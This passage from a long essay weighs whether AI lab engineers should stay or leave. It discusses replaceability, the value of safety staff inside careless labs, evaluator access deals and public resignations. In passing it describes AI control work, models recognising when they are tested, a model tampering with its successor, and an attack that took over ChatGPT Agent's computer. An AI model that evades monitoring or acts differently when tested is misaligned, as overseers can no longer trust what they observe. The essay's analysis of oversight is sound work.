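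The estimate also has to judge replaceability by the same standard in capabilities work and safety work. People in capabilities work can be tempted to say that others would do it anyway, and people in safety work that nobody else could. Either may be true, but someone who has moved between the two and changed their mind about replaceability each time should be suspicious of their estimates.

### George the chemist

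Suppose an engineer estimates that quitting would make things worse, because the replacement would pursue the work more eagerly. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will continue whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the post will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

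If only results matter, George should take the job, because his family gets an income and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams accepted that utilitarianism implies this, but doubted that it could be the right answer. He objected that the theory makes George as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around, and the theory requires him to set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have better results. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's convictions and actions.

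A critic can reply that George is protecting his conscience at the expense of the people the weapons may kill. This objection is serious when the difference in results is large, as it would be for an engineer who thinks that quitting would noticeably raise the chance of extinction. But 80,000 Hours, which mostly judges careers by their results, says that most moral theories that aren't purely about results forbid harming someone who would suffer the same harm anyway. Shooting a man is wrong even if a hitman is about to shoot him. 80,000 Hours adds that doing harmful work may damage a person's character and reputation, and encourage others to do the same.

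George's case is also simpler than real ones. Williams stipulates that the rival is keener, whereas an engineer usually learns about the likely replacement from a manager who wants them to stay. And George helps only by being worse at the job than his rival. A pretraining engineer who stayed for that reason would have to work slowly on purpose and hide it from colleagues. Few people could do that for long, and it would make the engineer hard to trust in any later safety role. So the George argument rarely gives a good reason to stay in capabilities work, even for someone who rejects Williams's conclusion.

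### When there are few safety staff

The labour-market model assumes that the employer still wants the work done after someone leaves. That is reasonable for pretraining, but a lab that loses a safety researcher may leave the post empty or give it to someone who takes the danger less seriously. The value of staying then depends on how many other worried people remain and what they can get done.

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a bad case, in which a company in a great hurry talks about AI risk but doesn't take misaligned AI very seriously, and employs ten people who do. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers. In his scenario, the ten have little political capital, so they can succeed only if letting them work is easier than firing them. Their safety measures have to use few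 resources and not make anyone else's job harder, or the company will undo those measures.

Shlegeris still thinks ten such people are much better than none and could reduce the risk substantially if they were thoughtful. He would like every major developer to have some. When people at a company with very few safety staff ask him whether to leave, he usually advises them to stay, though he says it depends on their skills. He excludes Anthropic from this advice because many people there would try to implement reasonable safety techniques, so one more adds much less. A person might still work there to do research that other companies could use.

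Contrary to a common intuition, the more careless the company, the more valuable a safety researcher may be inside it, provided that the company lets them do any safety work. Two people with direct experience of the labs doubted that such a company would.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, thought Shlegeris far overestimated the influence and resources of worried staff at such a company. He had the impression that few safety people had quit a leading lab to protest against its policies, and that none of them had seen staying as a viable option. Another commenter disputed the numbers, counting around six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. One former OpenAI employee said that untrustworthy leadership had been a significant reason for leaving, but bad safety policies had not. If policies had been the reason, the former employee said, they would have checked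 OpenAI's security measures more carefully and objected to specific ones internally before leaving.

Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, made a more practical objection. He thought virtually everything useful would make someone's work harder. In an interview with Wiblin, he explained that Google has to produce a single set of weights for Gemini and run it on a single system that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly affect many of the other requirements, so a safety researcher can rarely install something alone and has to ask other teams for information and help.

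A defender of Shlegeris's position replied that Shah was relying too much on his experience of Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Shah conceded one exception, which was checking logs after the fact to see how the company's own staff had used its models, since this slows few people down. He also agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that ten people chosen for their skill might achieve something, but thought ten random safety researchers probably wouldn't. So someone who is good at persuading other teams loses more influence by leaving than an equally good researcher who isn't.

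They also disagreed about computing power:

| Estimate for the ten people | Share of the company's computing power | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount alone | 1 percent | Ten of about 1,000 researchers |
| Shlegeris | 3 percent | Some requests are so clearly reasonable that the team gets more than its share |
| Shah | 0.3 percent | The team needs less than capabilities teams do, and its work is less useful to the company |

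Shah didn't think this gap was decisive, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3 percent. The disagreement about whether other teams will cooperate matters more, and nobody has tested which side is right. An employee can get some evidence by listing the safety changes they proposed in the past year and counting how many the company adopted and kept.

### How many safety staff the labs have

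Shlegeris's advice depends on how many safety people a company has, and the public figures are rough. Olson (2026) estimated in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, puts Olson's count at about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. It lists about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those figures are part of the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them.

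The total isn't very reliable. Mentat notes that Olson's column doesn't define "safety", and that alignment research, policy work, moderating abuse and attacking a model to find its weaknesses are different jobs. The total is also out of date, since Anthropic has grown quickly and OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its staff during 2026. OpenAI's merger of its safety and research groups in July makes a new count even harder.

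But the difference between the companies is so large that better counting is unlikely to remove it. If one person left a team of three at xAI, the company would lose a third of its safety staff, while OpenAI would lose about half a percent. By Shlegeris's reasoning, the person at xAI should be much more reluctant to leave, if they can get anything done there. The person at OpenAI should look at their own team instead of the total, because there may be only two people in the company who understand how to monitor its internal agents, however many others work on safety.

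### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known test of how much influence safety staff have. The company formed the team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, and dissolved it in May 2024. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

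That promise would amount to only 2 percent of the company's computing power if the total grew tenfold over a few years, because it was for a fifth of the original amount. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* thought Shlegeris's 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had promised. If so, 3 percent looks optimistic for a company that cares less about safety.

Even so, *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Leike said when he resigned that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then moved the remaining members to other teams.

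This is strong evidence that rank and a public promise don't guarantee safety staff control over resources. The team had both, and one of its leaders, Sutskever, had co-founded the company. The case is weaker evidence about safety staff in general, because Sutskever had been on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and the team may have lost support because of that dispute. The team did publish research while it existed, including a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

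Shlegeris could also take the story as support for his view, since he expects worried staff to succeed only with measures that require very little from the company. The plan needed a fifth of the computing power, so it depended on the leadership's continued goodwill, and it might have survived if it had needed only a small fraction of that amount.

After Leike left, OpenAI closed the team. The labour-market model would predict that an employer who valued the job would appoint new leaders and let the team carry on. But Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued working on alignment there, so much of his work moved with him. A safety researcher who is thinking about leaving should separately estimate how much work their employer would lose and how much of it would continue elsewhere.

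### Who remains, and how they change

When worried people leave, those who stay are less worried on average. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes how a company could cause this deliberately. If recognising a danger requires several facts, the company can have a different team work on each and discourage the teams from talking to each other, so that most employees never see the danger. It can also fire anyone who seems to see it, though such people may well leave on their own. The company can then consist entirely of people who would refuse to take the risk if they understood it.

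The loss can be greater than one person's work. A worried employee may find it easier to ask an awkward question in a meeting if a colleague is likely to agree. 80,000 Hours thinks an employee may become part of a company's "conscience", especially at a smaller company, by discussing harmful decisions with colleagues or organising complaints. But it warns that this often won't make a difference and could backfire, and it wouldn't make influence over the culture a main reason for taking a job. A commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested that a company tired of trouble from worried staff might stop hiring them.

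Critics fear, however, that safety people who stay will gradually stop worrying. Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, is among those who think that safety people inside the labs come to share the labs' views. Some people consulted by 80,000 Hours advised against working at these companies for a similar reason. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, but it expects social influence to have some effect. Colleagues can also change a person's mind with good arguments, which can feel the same to that person as social influence. Pay and shares also encourage employees to adopt the company's views.

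No study has measured how often this happens. Zarkesh's admission of motivated reasoning is one example, but people who stay can say the opposite, that they learned things outsiders don't know. Each group has a reason to believe its own account.

To compare the two fears with invented numbers, suppose a lab has 100 worried employees, and each year one in ten of those still worried stops worrying for bad reasons. After five years, 59 are still worried. If all 100 had resigned at the start, the lab would have none of them, so drift alone doesn't make leaving better for the lab's culture. But people who drift stop working on the problem, when they could have left, stayed worried and worked on it elsewhere. Over the five years, an average of about 82 would be worried. To make up for the drift, a year of work by a worried employee would therefore have to be about 1.2 times as useful as a year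 of work outside, or about 1.8 times if three in ten drifted each year. Both figures leave out any harm that people do after they stop worrying.

How fast a person's views drift surely depends on their surroundings. A researcher on a large team that shares the concern hears objections to the company's decisions every day and may drift very little, while the only worried person in a department hears almost no objections. This is a problem for Shlegeris's argument, because it is hardest to stay worried in the places where one more worried person matters most. Someone who stays in such a place needs regular contact with people outside the company who will tell them when their views have changed and ask them why.

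## Comparing research, evaluation and government jobs outside the labs

Quitting a capabilities job may slow a lab down slightly, but the engineer's next job can easily matter more. Four kinds of employer outside the labs work on the same risks:

- Non-profit research groups, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, look for ways to make AI systems safer and easier to control. They choose their own questions, but they mostly experiment on models that anyone can rent or download, using computing power they have to pay for.
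- Evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test whether models have dangerous abilities or would secretly work against their developers. They need the labs' cooperation for much of this, and the labs want some control over publication in return.
- Government institutes, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models on behalf of the state, sometimes before release. Their staff have a direct route to officials but work under a government's priorities and publication rules.
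- Policy groups write forecasts, analysis and proposals for new rules. They include RAND, a large research institute with many government clients, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and MIRI, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. They rarely need a lab's permission for anything.

In general, the more a job depends on access to a lab, the less freely the person doing it can write about that lab.

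### What engineers lose when they leave

People who leave a lab may lose good experimental infrastructure, inside information and strong collaborators, as well as strong models and computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Someone drafting a law on reporting accidents needs very little of this, and researchers can study many AI weaknesses on models that anyone can download. But nobody outside a lab can study how its frontier model changes during training unless the lab shares checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way.

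Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the last checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that isn't enough. A model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. In addition, a model may recognise that it is being tested. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it. Apollo would benefit from the access it is asking for, but the Hugging Face example still supports its argument.

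A person who leaves also stops hearing about the lab's plans, and what they already know goes out of date. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, expected to lose some information about the most advanced systems. He thought public information was enough to show that governments should act urgently. He also thought the gap between the labs' internal models and publicly available ones wasn't large. That is no longer a safe assumption, because much of the current concern is about models that only the labs' own staff can use.

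### Outsiders with lab-level access

Some outsiders now get much of this access without joining a lab. The early arrangements were informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes pilots in which companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing credits. According to the same source, METR's predecessor would have needed to test and fine-tune the final version of GPT-4 to judge its dangerous abilities reliably.

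For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Evaluators then began working inside the companies. METR and Redwood tried this at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, and Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, went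 through the terms. Three of these arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | People | What they can see | What they can publish | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | One researcher from each, accompanied on site, for three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and they couldn't independently disclose the redactions | CNA |
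| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six staff with office space and company computers | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Their findings, without a company veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | NDTV |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Zvi |

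The terms improved a lot within a few months. Zvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

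These posts are also scarce. METR has six people inside Anthropic and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI, so an engineer who joins an evaluator might not get one.

An outside job can also help a lab build stronger models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training, partly for debugging, and that their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will publish what it finds, and the work may well make the models safer. But an engineer should weigh that benefit against any acceleration of AI capabilities, as with a job at the lab.

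Government institutes have had early access for longer. The American and British institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. In 2025 CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI later found two security flaws and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this as a success for the partnership, and it is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a lab has missed. But OpenAI took part voluntarily, and a government team can't count on that cooperation if its findings become more embarrassing.

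### Independence

An evaluator that criticises a lab too harshly could lose its access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California lawmaker Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says she has heard evaluators say they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to use evaluators with full editorial control and to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff.

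Someone who leaves a lab mainly to speak freely may be happier at a policy group than at an evaluator. The policy group will know less about what happens inside the labs, but it can publish a harsh report without losing access it needs for the next one.

Shares in a former employer can also be an obstacle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, so an engineer who wants to assess a former employer will probably have to sell their shares first. 80,000 Hours warns that governments may also worry about a candidate's remaining stake.

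### Miles Brundage

Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI. He began as a research scientist on its policy team, later led policy research, and ended as senior adviser on "AGI readiness", which meant preparing the company and the world for increasingly capable AI. Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, gives three connected reasons for leaving in October 2024:

- He had no time for some research he thought important, and OpenAI's reviews made it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about.
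- He wanted to be less biased, and for other people to see him as less biased.
- He had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do.

He accepted that a company needs some limits on what its staff publish, and had helped write OpenAI's. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, also ran into trouble over research. According to Fortune (2024), Altman criticised her for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

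When Brundage left OpenAI, he still thought it was one of the best places for most people to have an impact, particularly in safety and security. His argument for leaving applied to policy research, where readers have good reason to doubt a company's employees. OpenAI offered his next project money, computing credits and early access to models, and would have had no right to review its publications. He hadn't decided whether to accept when he left, because even unconditional support could make him less independent, or make him seem so.

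He then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 and works on how outside auditors could check the labs' claims about safety and security. AVERI plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a large auditing firm. At the launch, Brundage and more than 30 co-authors published a paper that sets out four levels of assurance, from limited outside testing (much like what the labs already allowed) to checks strong enough to support an international treaty (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that his staff helped write the first standard of a new association of evaluators, and that a colleague has built a tool for judging the quality of AI benchmarks.

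Brundage could have done some of this research at OpenAI, since he had already published on all of his planned topics, either there or before he joined. But an OpenAI employee couldn't credibly have run an institute that sets standards for OpenAI and its competitors. Brundage has also argued for auditing whole companies instead of single models, a theme of *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Other labs would reasonably distrust that proposal if it came from a competitor.

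Another drawback of leaving was the fifteen months between his departure and AVERI's launch, although he was working for much of that time. Someone who expects very powerful AI within three years has good reason to consider joining an existing organisation instead of taking more than a year of that time to build one.

It is also unclear how much influence AVERI has had. Within a year of its launch, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators access, which is close to what AVERI wanted. But the summer's incidents and political pressure also pushed the labs in that direction, and nobody can separate AVERI's contribution from those other influences.

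### Rosie Campbell

Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety rules for customers who build products on its models. She then moved to policy research and worked closely with Brundage on tests for dangerous abilities, the governance of AI agents, and whether AI systems could be sentient. She left in late 2024.

In her farewell message to colleagues, Campbell said she had always cared about OpenAI's mission but now believed she could pursue it better outside. Brundage had left, OpenAI had disbanded the AGI Readiness team, and she couldn't see a place to continue the same work there. Some changes at the company over the previous year had unsettled her, as had the departure of many people who had shaped its culture. She asked those who stayed to consider that OpenAI's approach to safety might not be enough for the much more powerful systems it expected to build.

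She had no other job lined up and planned to rest, write and talk to people about what the field was missing before committing to anything. By 2025 she was helping to lead Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration.

Campbell could have done this kind of research at OpenAI for a while. She praised the company for having supported work on unusual policy questions, including digital sentience, but that support became much less useful to her once her team was gone. Her role had largely disappeared, so her case for leaving was simpler than that of Brundage, who gave up what he described as his dream job.

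Her departure also makes it harder to estimate the effect of Brundage leaving. Someone who leads a small team should consider which colleagues might follow them out and what those colleagues would do next. She and Brundage both did useful work elsewhere, but OpenAI lost two people who had spent years thinking about problems it still had to solve.

### Pay and hiring

Nearly every move out of a lab means a pay cut, and 80,000 Hours says that government institutes struggle to recruit because they can't match what AI companies pay. Pay at non-profits varies more. AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. That includes costs other than salaries, so the average salary must be well below it, but such a budget leaves room to pay far more than an ordinary charity. Applicants can often check pay in advance, because American non-profits report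 the pay of their leaders and best-paid employees in public tax filings, and government job notices usually give a salary range.

Technical staff from a lab should be strong candidates for research and evaluation jobs. Rogero thinks anyone a lab would hire as a machine-learning researcher today can probably do high-quality research elsewhere. Policy work is a bigger change because it requires clear writing and some knowledge of how governments work, and an engineering record doesn't demonstrate either. Government jobs may also require a particular nationality or a security clearance.

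Auditing needs both technical and governance skills. Kahn reports that few people have both, and that the companies they would audit often lure them away with lucrative offers. Brundage's solution is mixed teams, with perhaps one person each from an accounting firm, cybersecurity, an AI safety non-profit and academia. An engineer doesn't need both sets of skills to be useful on such a team.

### Whether people, managers or money are scarce

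A new recruit adds most where an employer has money but can't find suitable people. If the employer has good applicants but no money to pay them, a donor would help more. The evidence suggests that some organisations are short of suitable people and others are short of money.

METR probably needs skilled people more than another small donation. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and by November it had a team inside Anthropic and two assessments to run at OpenAI. When AVERI launched, by contrast, it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target, and Brundage said more donations would let it hire more excellent people.

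Managers may be scarcer than either at new organisations. Brundage had never started a non-profit and asked for help from people with experience in management, operations and fundraising. That suggests an opening for lab employees who aren't researchers. An operations manager whose job at a lab mostly helps the company grow could make a small safety group much more effective, and might be harder to replace there than at the lab.

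Evaluators have also lacked access. METR's staff once thought that the labs' unwillingness to share information limited them more than any shortage of capacity or expertise. The 2026 agreements have eased this for a few organisations, which may now increasingly be short of people who can use that access well. At the others, one more engineer won't help much with a question that only a lab's internal data can answer. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon be unable to check claims about losing control of AI.

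All of this evidence comes from organisations describing their own needs, often while asking for money or access. An engineer with an offer can get better evidence by asking the employer how long the post has been open, who it would hire otherwise, and what else it would do with the money.

### Career capital

Career capital means the skills, reputation and contacts that make a person more useful later. 80,000 Hours thinks labs are among the best places to get it, because their employees learn how the most advanced systems work and meet many of the people who will influence how AI develops. It considers this especially valuable early in a career, when people have little direct effect and more time to use what they learn.

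Brundage, for example, says he learned at OpenAI that nobody was forcing the companies to work with outside experts, which became part of his case for AVERI. He also advises Epoch AI and RAND, according to IFP's *Miles Brundage*. But he had worked at Oxford and in the US Department of Energy before he joined OpenAI, so his reputation isn't entirely due to the lab. The same is true of Miranda Bogen, who led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now directs an AI governance group at a Washington non-profit. She had co-written research on bias in Facebook's advertising before she went to Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

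Engineers learn less from each additional year at a lab. In the first year they learn how the lab trains and tests its models and how it makes decisions. By the fourth they are mostly keeping that knowledge up to date. Suppose one more year at a lab would make someone 10 percent more useful in every later year of safety work, and that their work during the extra year does neither good nor harm. If they have 20 working years left, including the extra one, staying gives them the equivalent of 20.9 years of safety work instead of 20, but if they have only five, it gives them 4.4 instead of five. The break-even point is 11 years, so someone who expects AI to transform the world within a decade shouldn't stay just to learn, unless the extra year would make them much more than 10 percent more useful.

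The labs may also be losing their advantage as places to learn. METR's staff at Anthropic now see much of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, and 80,000 Hours thinks non-profits, governments and universities often offer good career capital too. An engineer who has spent several years at a lab will probably learn more from a first year at one of these organisations than from another year on the same team.

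## Speaking out: resigning in public or dissenting as an employee

An engineer who leaves a lab can go quietly or explain why in public. One who stays can object, to a manager or in public. Speaking out may change what colleagues, voters and politicians believe about the danger. If the lab could easily replace the engineer, that could matter more than the work the lab loses when they leave.

### Exit and voice

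In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Employees can use both, whereas unhappy diners mostly use exit, because trying another restaurant is easier than reforming one, and unhappy citizens mostly use voice, because changing countries is hard.

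Managers listen more carefully to dissent from someone who might leave and whom they would miss. Employees who are hard to replace and have enough savings to quit therefore have the most influence. At a frontier lab, this may give a pretraining engineer more influence than a safety researcher. Employees lose this leverage once they resign.

Actually leaving can weaken dissent within an organization. Hirschman asked why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so they no longer complained to the railways, and public money covered the lost revenue. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who once focused on long-term risks had left (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*).

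Hirschman also considered organisations that keep affecting people after they leave. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives in a town where most people went to the public one. Likewise, an engineer who quits over the risk of extinction still faces that risk. Hirschman thought people in this position could resign and then fight the organisation from outside.

He also warned that as an organisation becomes more dangerous, its worried members feel more strongly that they have to stay to prevent the worst, so leaving gets harder as the case for it grows. His example was officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign over it. Their colleagues treated them as the official doubters, which eased the doubters' consciences and made their objections predictable and easy to ignore. A lab employee who always raises safety in meetings should check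 how often this has changed a decision.

### When people believe a resignation

Labs themselves often warn about AI, but many people don't believe them. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Such a warning does a company little harm and may even help it.

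An engineer's warning is harder to explain away when the engineer gives up a lot of money to make it. Economists call this a costly signal, because people who don't hold the belief are much less likely to give up the money. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a lab employee really expects a catastrophe. If a reporter asked, 90 percent of the employees who expect one would express concern, but so would 60 percent of the others, perhaps because it makes their work sound important. Hearing the employee express concern should raise the listener's estimate only to 39 percent. Suppose also that each year 5 percent of those who expect a catastrophe resign in protest, and 0.5 percent of the others do. If the employee resigns in protest, the estimate should rise from 30 percent to 81 percent.

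All of these numbers are invented, but the calculation also helps answer the common retort that lab employees can't really believe their own warnings because they still work there. Staying is weak evidence because nearly everyone stays in either case. On these numbers, an employee who stays for another year lowers the estimate from 30 percent to 29.

Resigning can also be less of a sacrifice than it appears. Someone whose shares have vested, or who was about to leave anyway, gives up much less than someone who forfeits unvested shares. The next employer may even like the publicity.

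A person can be sincere and still be wrong. People have given away their homes because they expected the world to end on a particular date. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he wasn't concerned by Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI and expected progress simply to continue. An engineer's sacrifice is not evidence against his view. To change what a listener thinks about the danger itself, the engineer also has to know something the listener doesn't, such as how the company behaved after an accident.

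### Jacob Coxon

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, and safety advocates find that kind of job the hardest to defend. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't really absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff had, but felt they had to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

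Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had spent just four months at Anthropic. *Fortune* ran the Associated Press story, Huamani's (2026) *‘Gambling with our lives’*, under a headline that wrongly gave him three years there. The story itself gives three years as his total at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. He therefore knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic, the company named in most of the headlines.

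Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months, and Coxon left after four, so he kept none. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. This is a good answer to the charge of doom marketing, at least in his case. He probably also gave up a lot of money, since Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan.

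He kept equity in OpenAI, which could have given him a financial motive to criticise a competitor. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, and a law that slowed both companies would presumably reduce the value of his remaining shares.

Coxon told Axios that he had not witnessed Anthropic compromising on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would later force the company to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He had observed first-hand that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. The fear of OpenAI and China inside the company also sometimes seemed excessive to him, which is close to what Zarkesh reported.

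Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that an informed person was frightened enough to give up a lot of money, but weak evidence that Anthropic had done anything wrong. That distinction is easy to lose when a post spreads this widely. The post had more than 115 million views by the time of the interview, and most people who saw it surely never read the interview.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic then backed him in public. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here". Marks, posting in a personal capacity, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Nolan thought this set the resignation apart from earlier ones, and that seems right. Senior colleagues with much more experience of the company confirmed his account of what people there believe, so listeners didn't have to rely on someone who had been there for four months. His resignation also gave Hubinger and Marks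 a much larger audience than usual.

Others were doubtful. The investor and researcher Azeem Azhar, whom Deutscher quotes, suggested that if Anthropic is honest about the danger, the risk should appear in its S-1, the document a company files for investors before it sells shares in the United States. That is a better test than another blog post because investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its S-1.

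### David Robinson

Robinson had much more experience with the subject of his complaint. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. *The Atlantic* published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", on 3 October 2026.

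Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards as problems emerge. Most software improves this way, and it works well when the mistakes are small enough to repair. Robinson thinks AI is getting too powerful for this approach and needs safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. He blamed a culture of people who had succeeded through extreme confidence and assumed they could solve problems as they arose.

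Robinson asked for two changes, which Mint quotes:

- AI companies should rely more on the safety expertise that other fields already have.
- Before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's, researchers need new science to ensure that these systems make safe choices when nobody is watching.

A lab could begin the first change next week by hiring people who have run nuclear plants or investigated air crashes. The second is much more demanding because nobody has the science he describes. If the companies took him literally, they would have to stop building more capable models until somebody developed it. But he didn't present it as a call for a ban, and Business Today quotes him as wanting to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws". That makes his proposal hard to act on, because legislators can't require a company to be humble in the way they can require a safety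 report.

OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. This partly answers Robinson's charge of carelessness, but it doesn't meet his second demand. He was asking how a model would behave when unobserved, and monitoring is a form of observation. The reply also leaves OpenAI to decide when to slow down, and Robinson had just said he didn't trust its judgement on that.

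His reputation gave his resignation more weight than a stranger's would have had. Matias (2026), who knows him, described him as unusually principled and pragmatic, and urged people to take notice because someone like this had decided the problem was too deep to fix from inside. People who have spent years patiently solving problems inside an institution are probably taken more seriously when they leave than people who were always threatening to go.

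But OpenAI lost the person who led the writing of its safety reports, which outsiders depend on. Nobody can tell yet whether his successor will be less candid, but if so, the public may learn less from the next dozen reports than it did from one essay.

### Sharma, Hitzig and Adler

Mrinank Sharma's letter, in February 2026, was much vaguer. He wrote about how hard it had been to let values govern actions, but gave no checkable example. Anthropic thanked him for his research and told CNN that he had not been head of safety or in charge of the company's broader safeguards. Because he had made no specific accusation, the company could just correct the public's impression of his seniority. He planned to study poetry and become "invisible", as Tech Brew (2026) reported, so he wasn't going to pursue the matter.

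Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI that same week, argued in a *New York Times* essay that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit this. OpenAI had promised to label the ads, but Hitzig expected its promises to weaken over time, as she thought Facebook's had. Her warning is more useful to a regulator than Sharma's because anyone can check in a few years whether she was right, though it concerns a much smaller harm than extinction.

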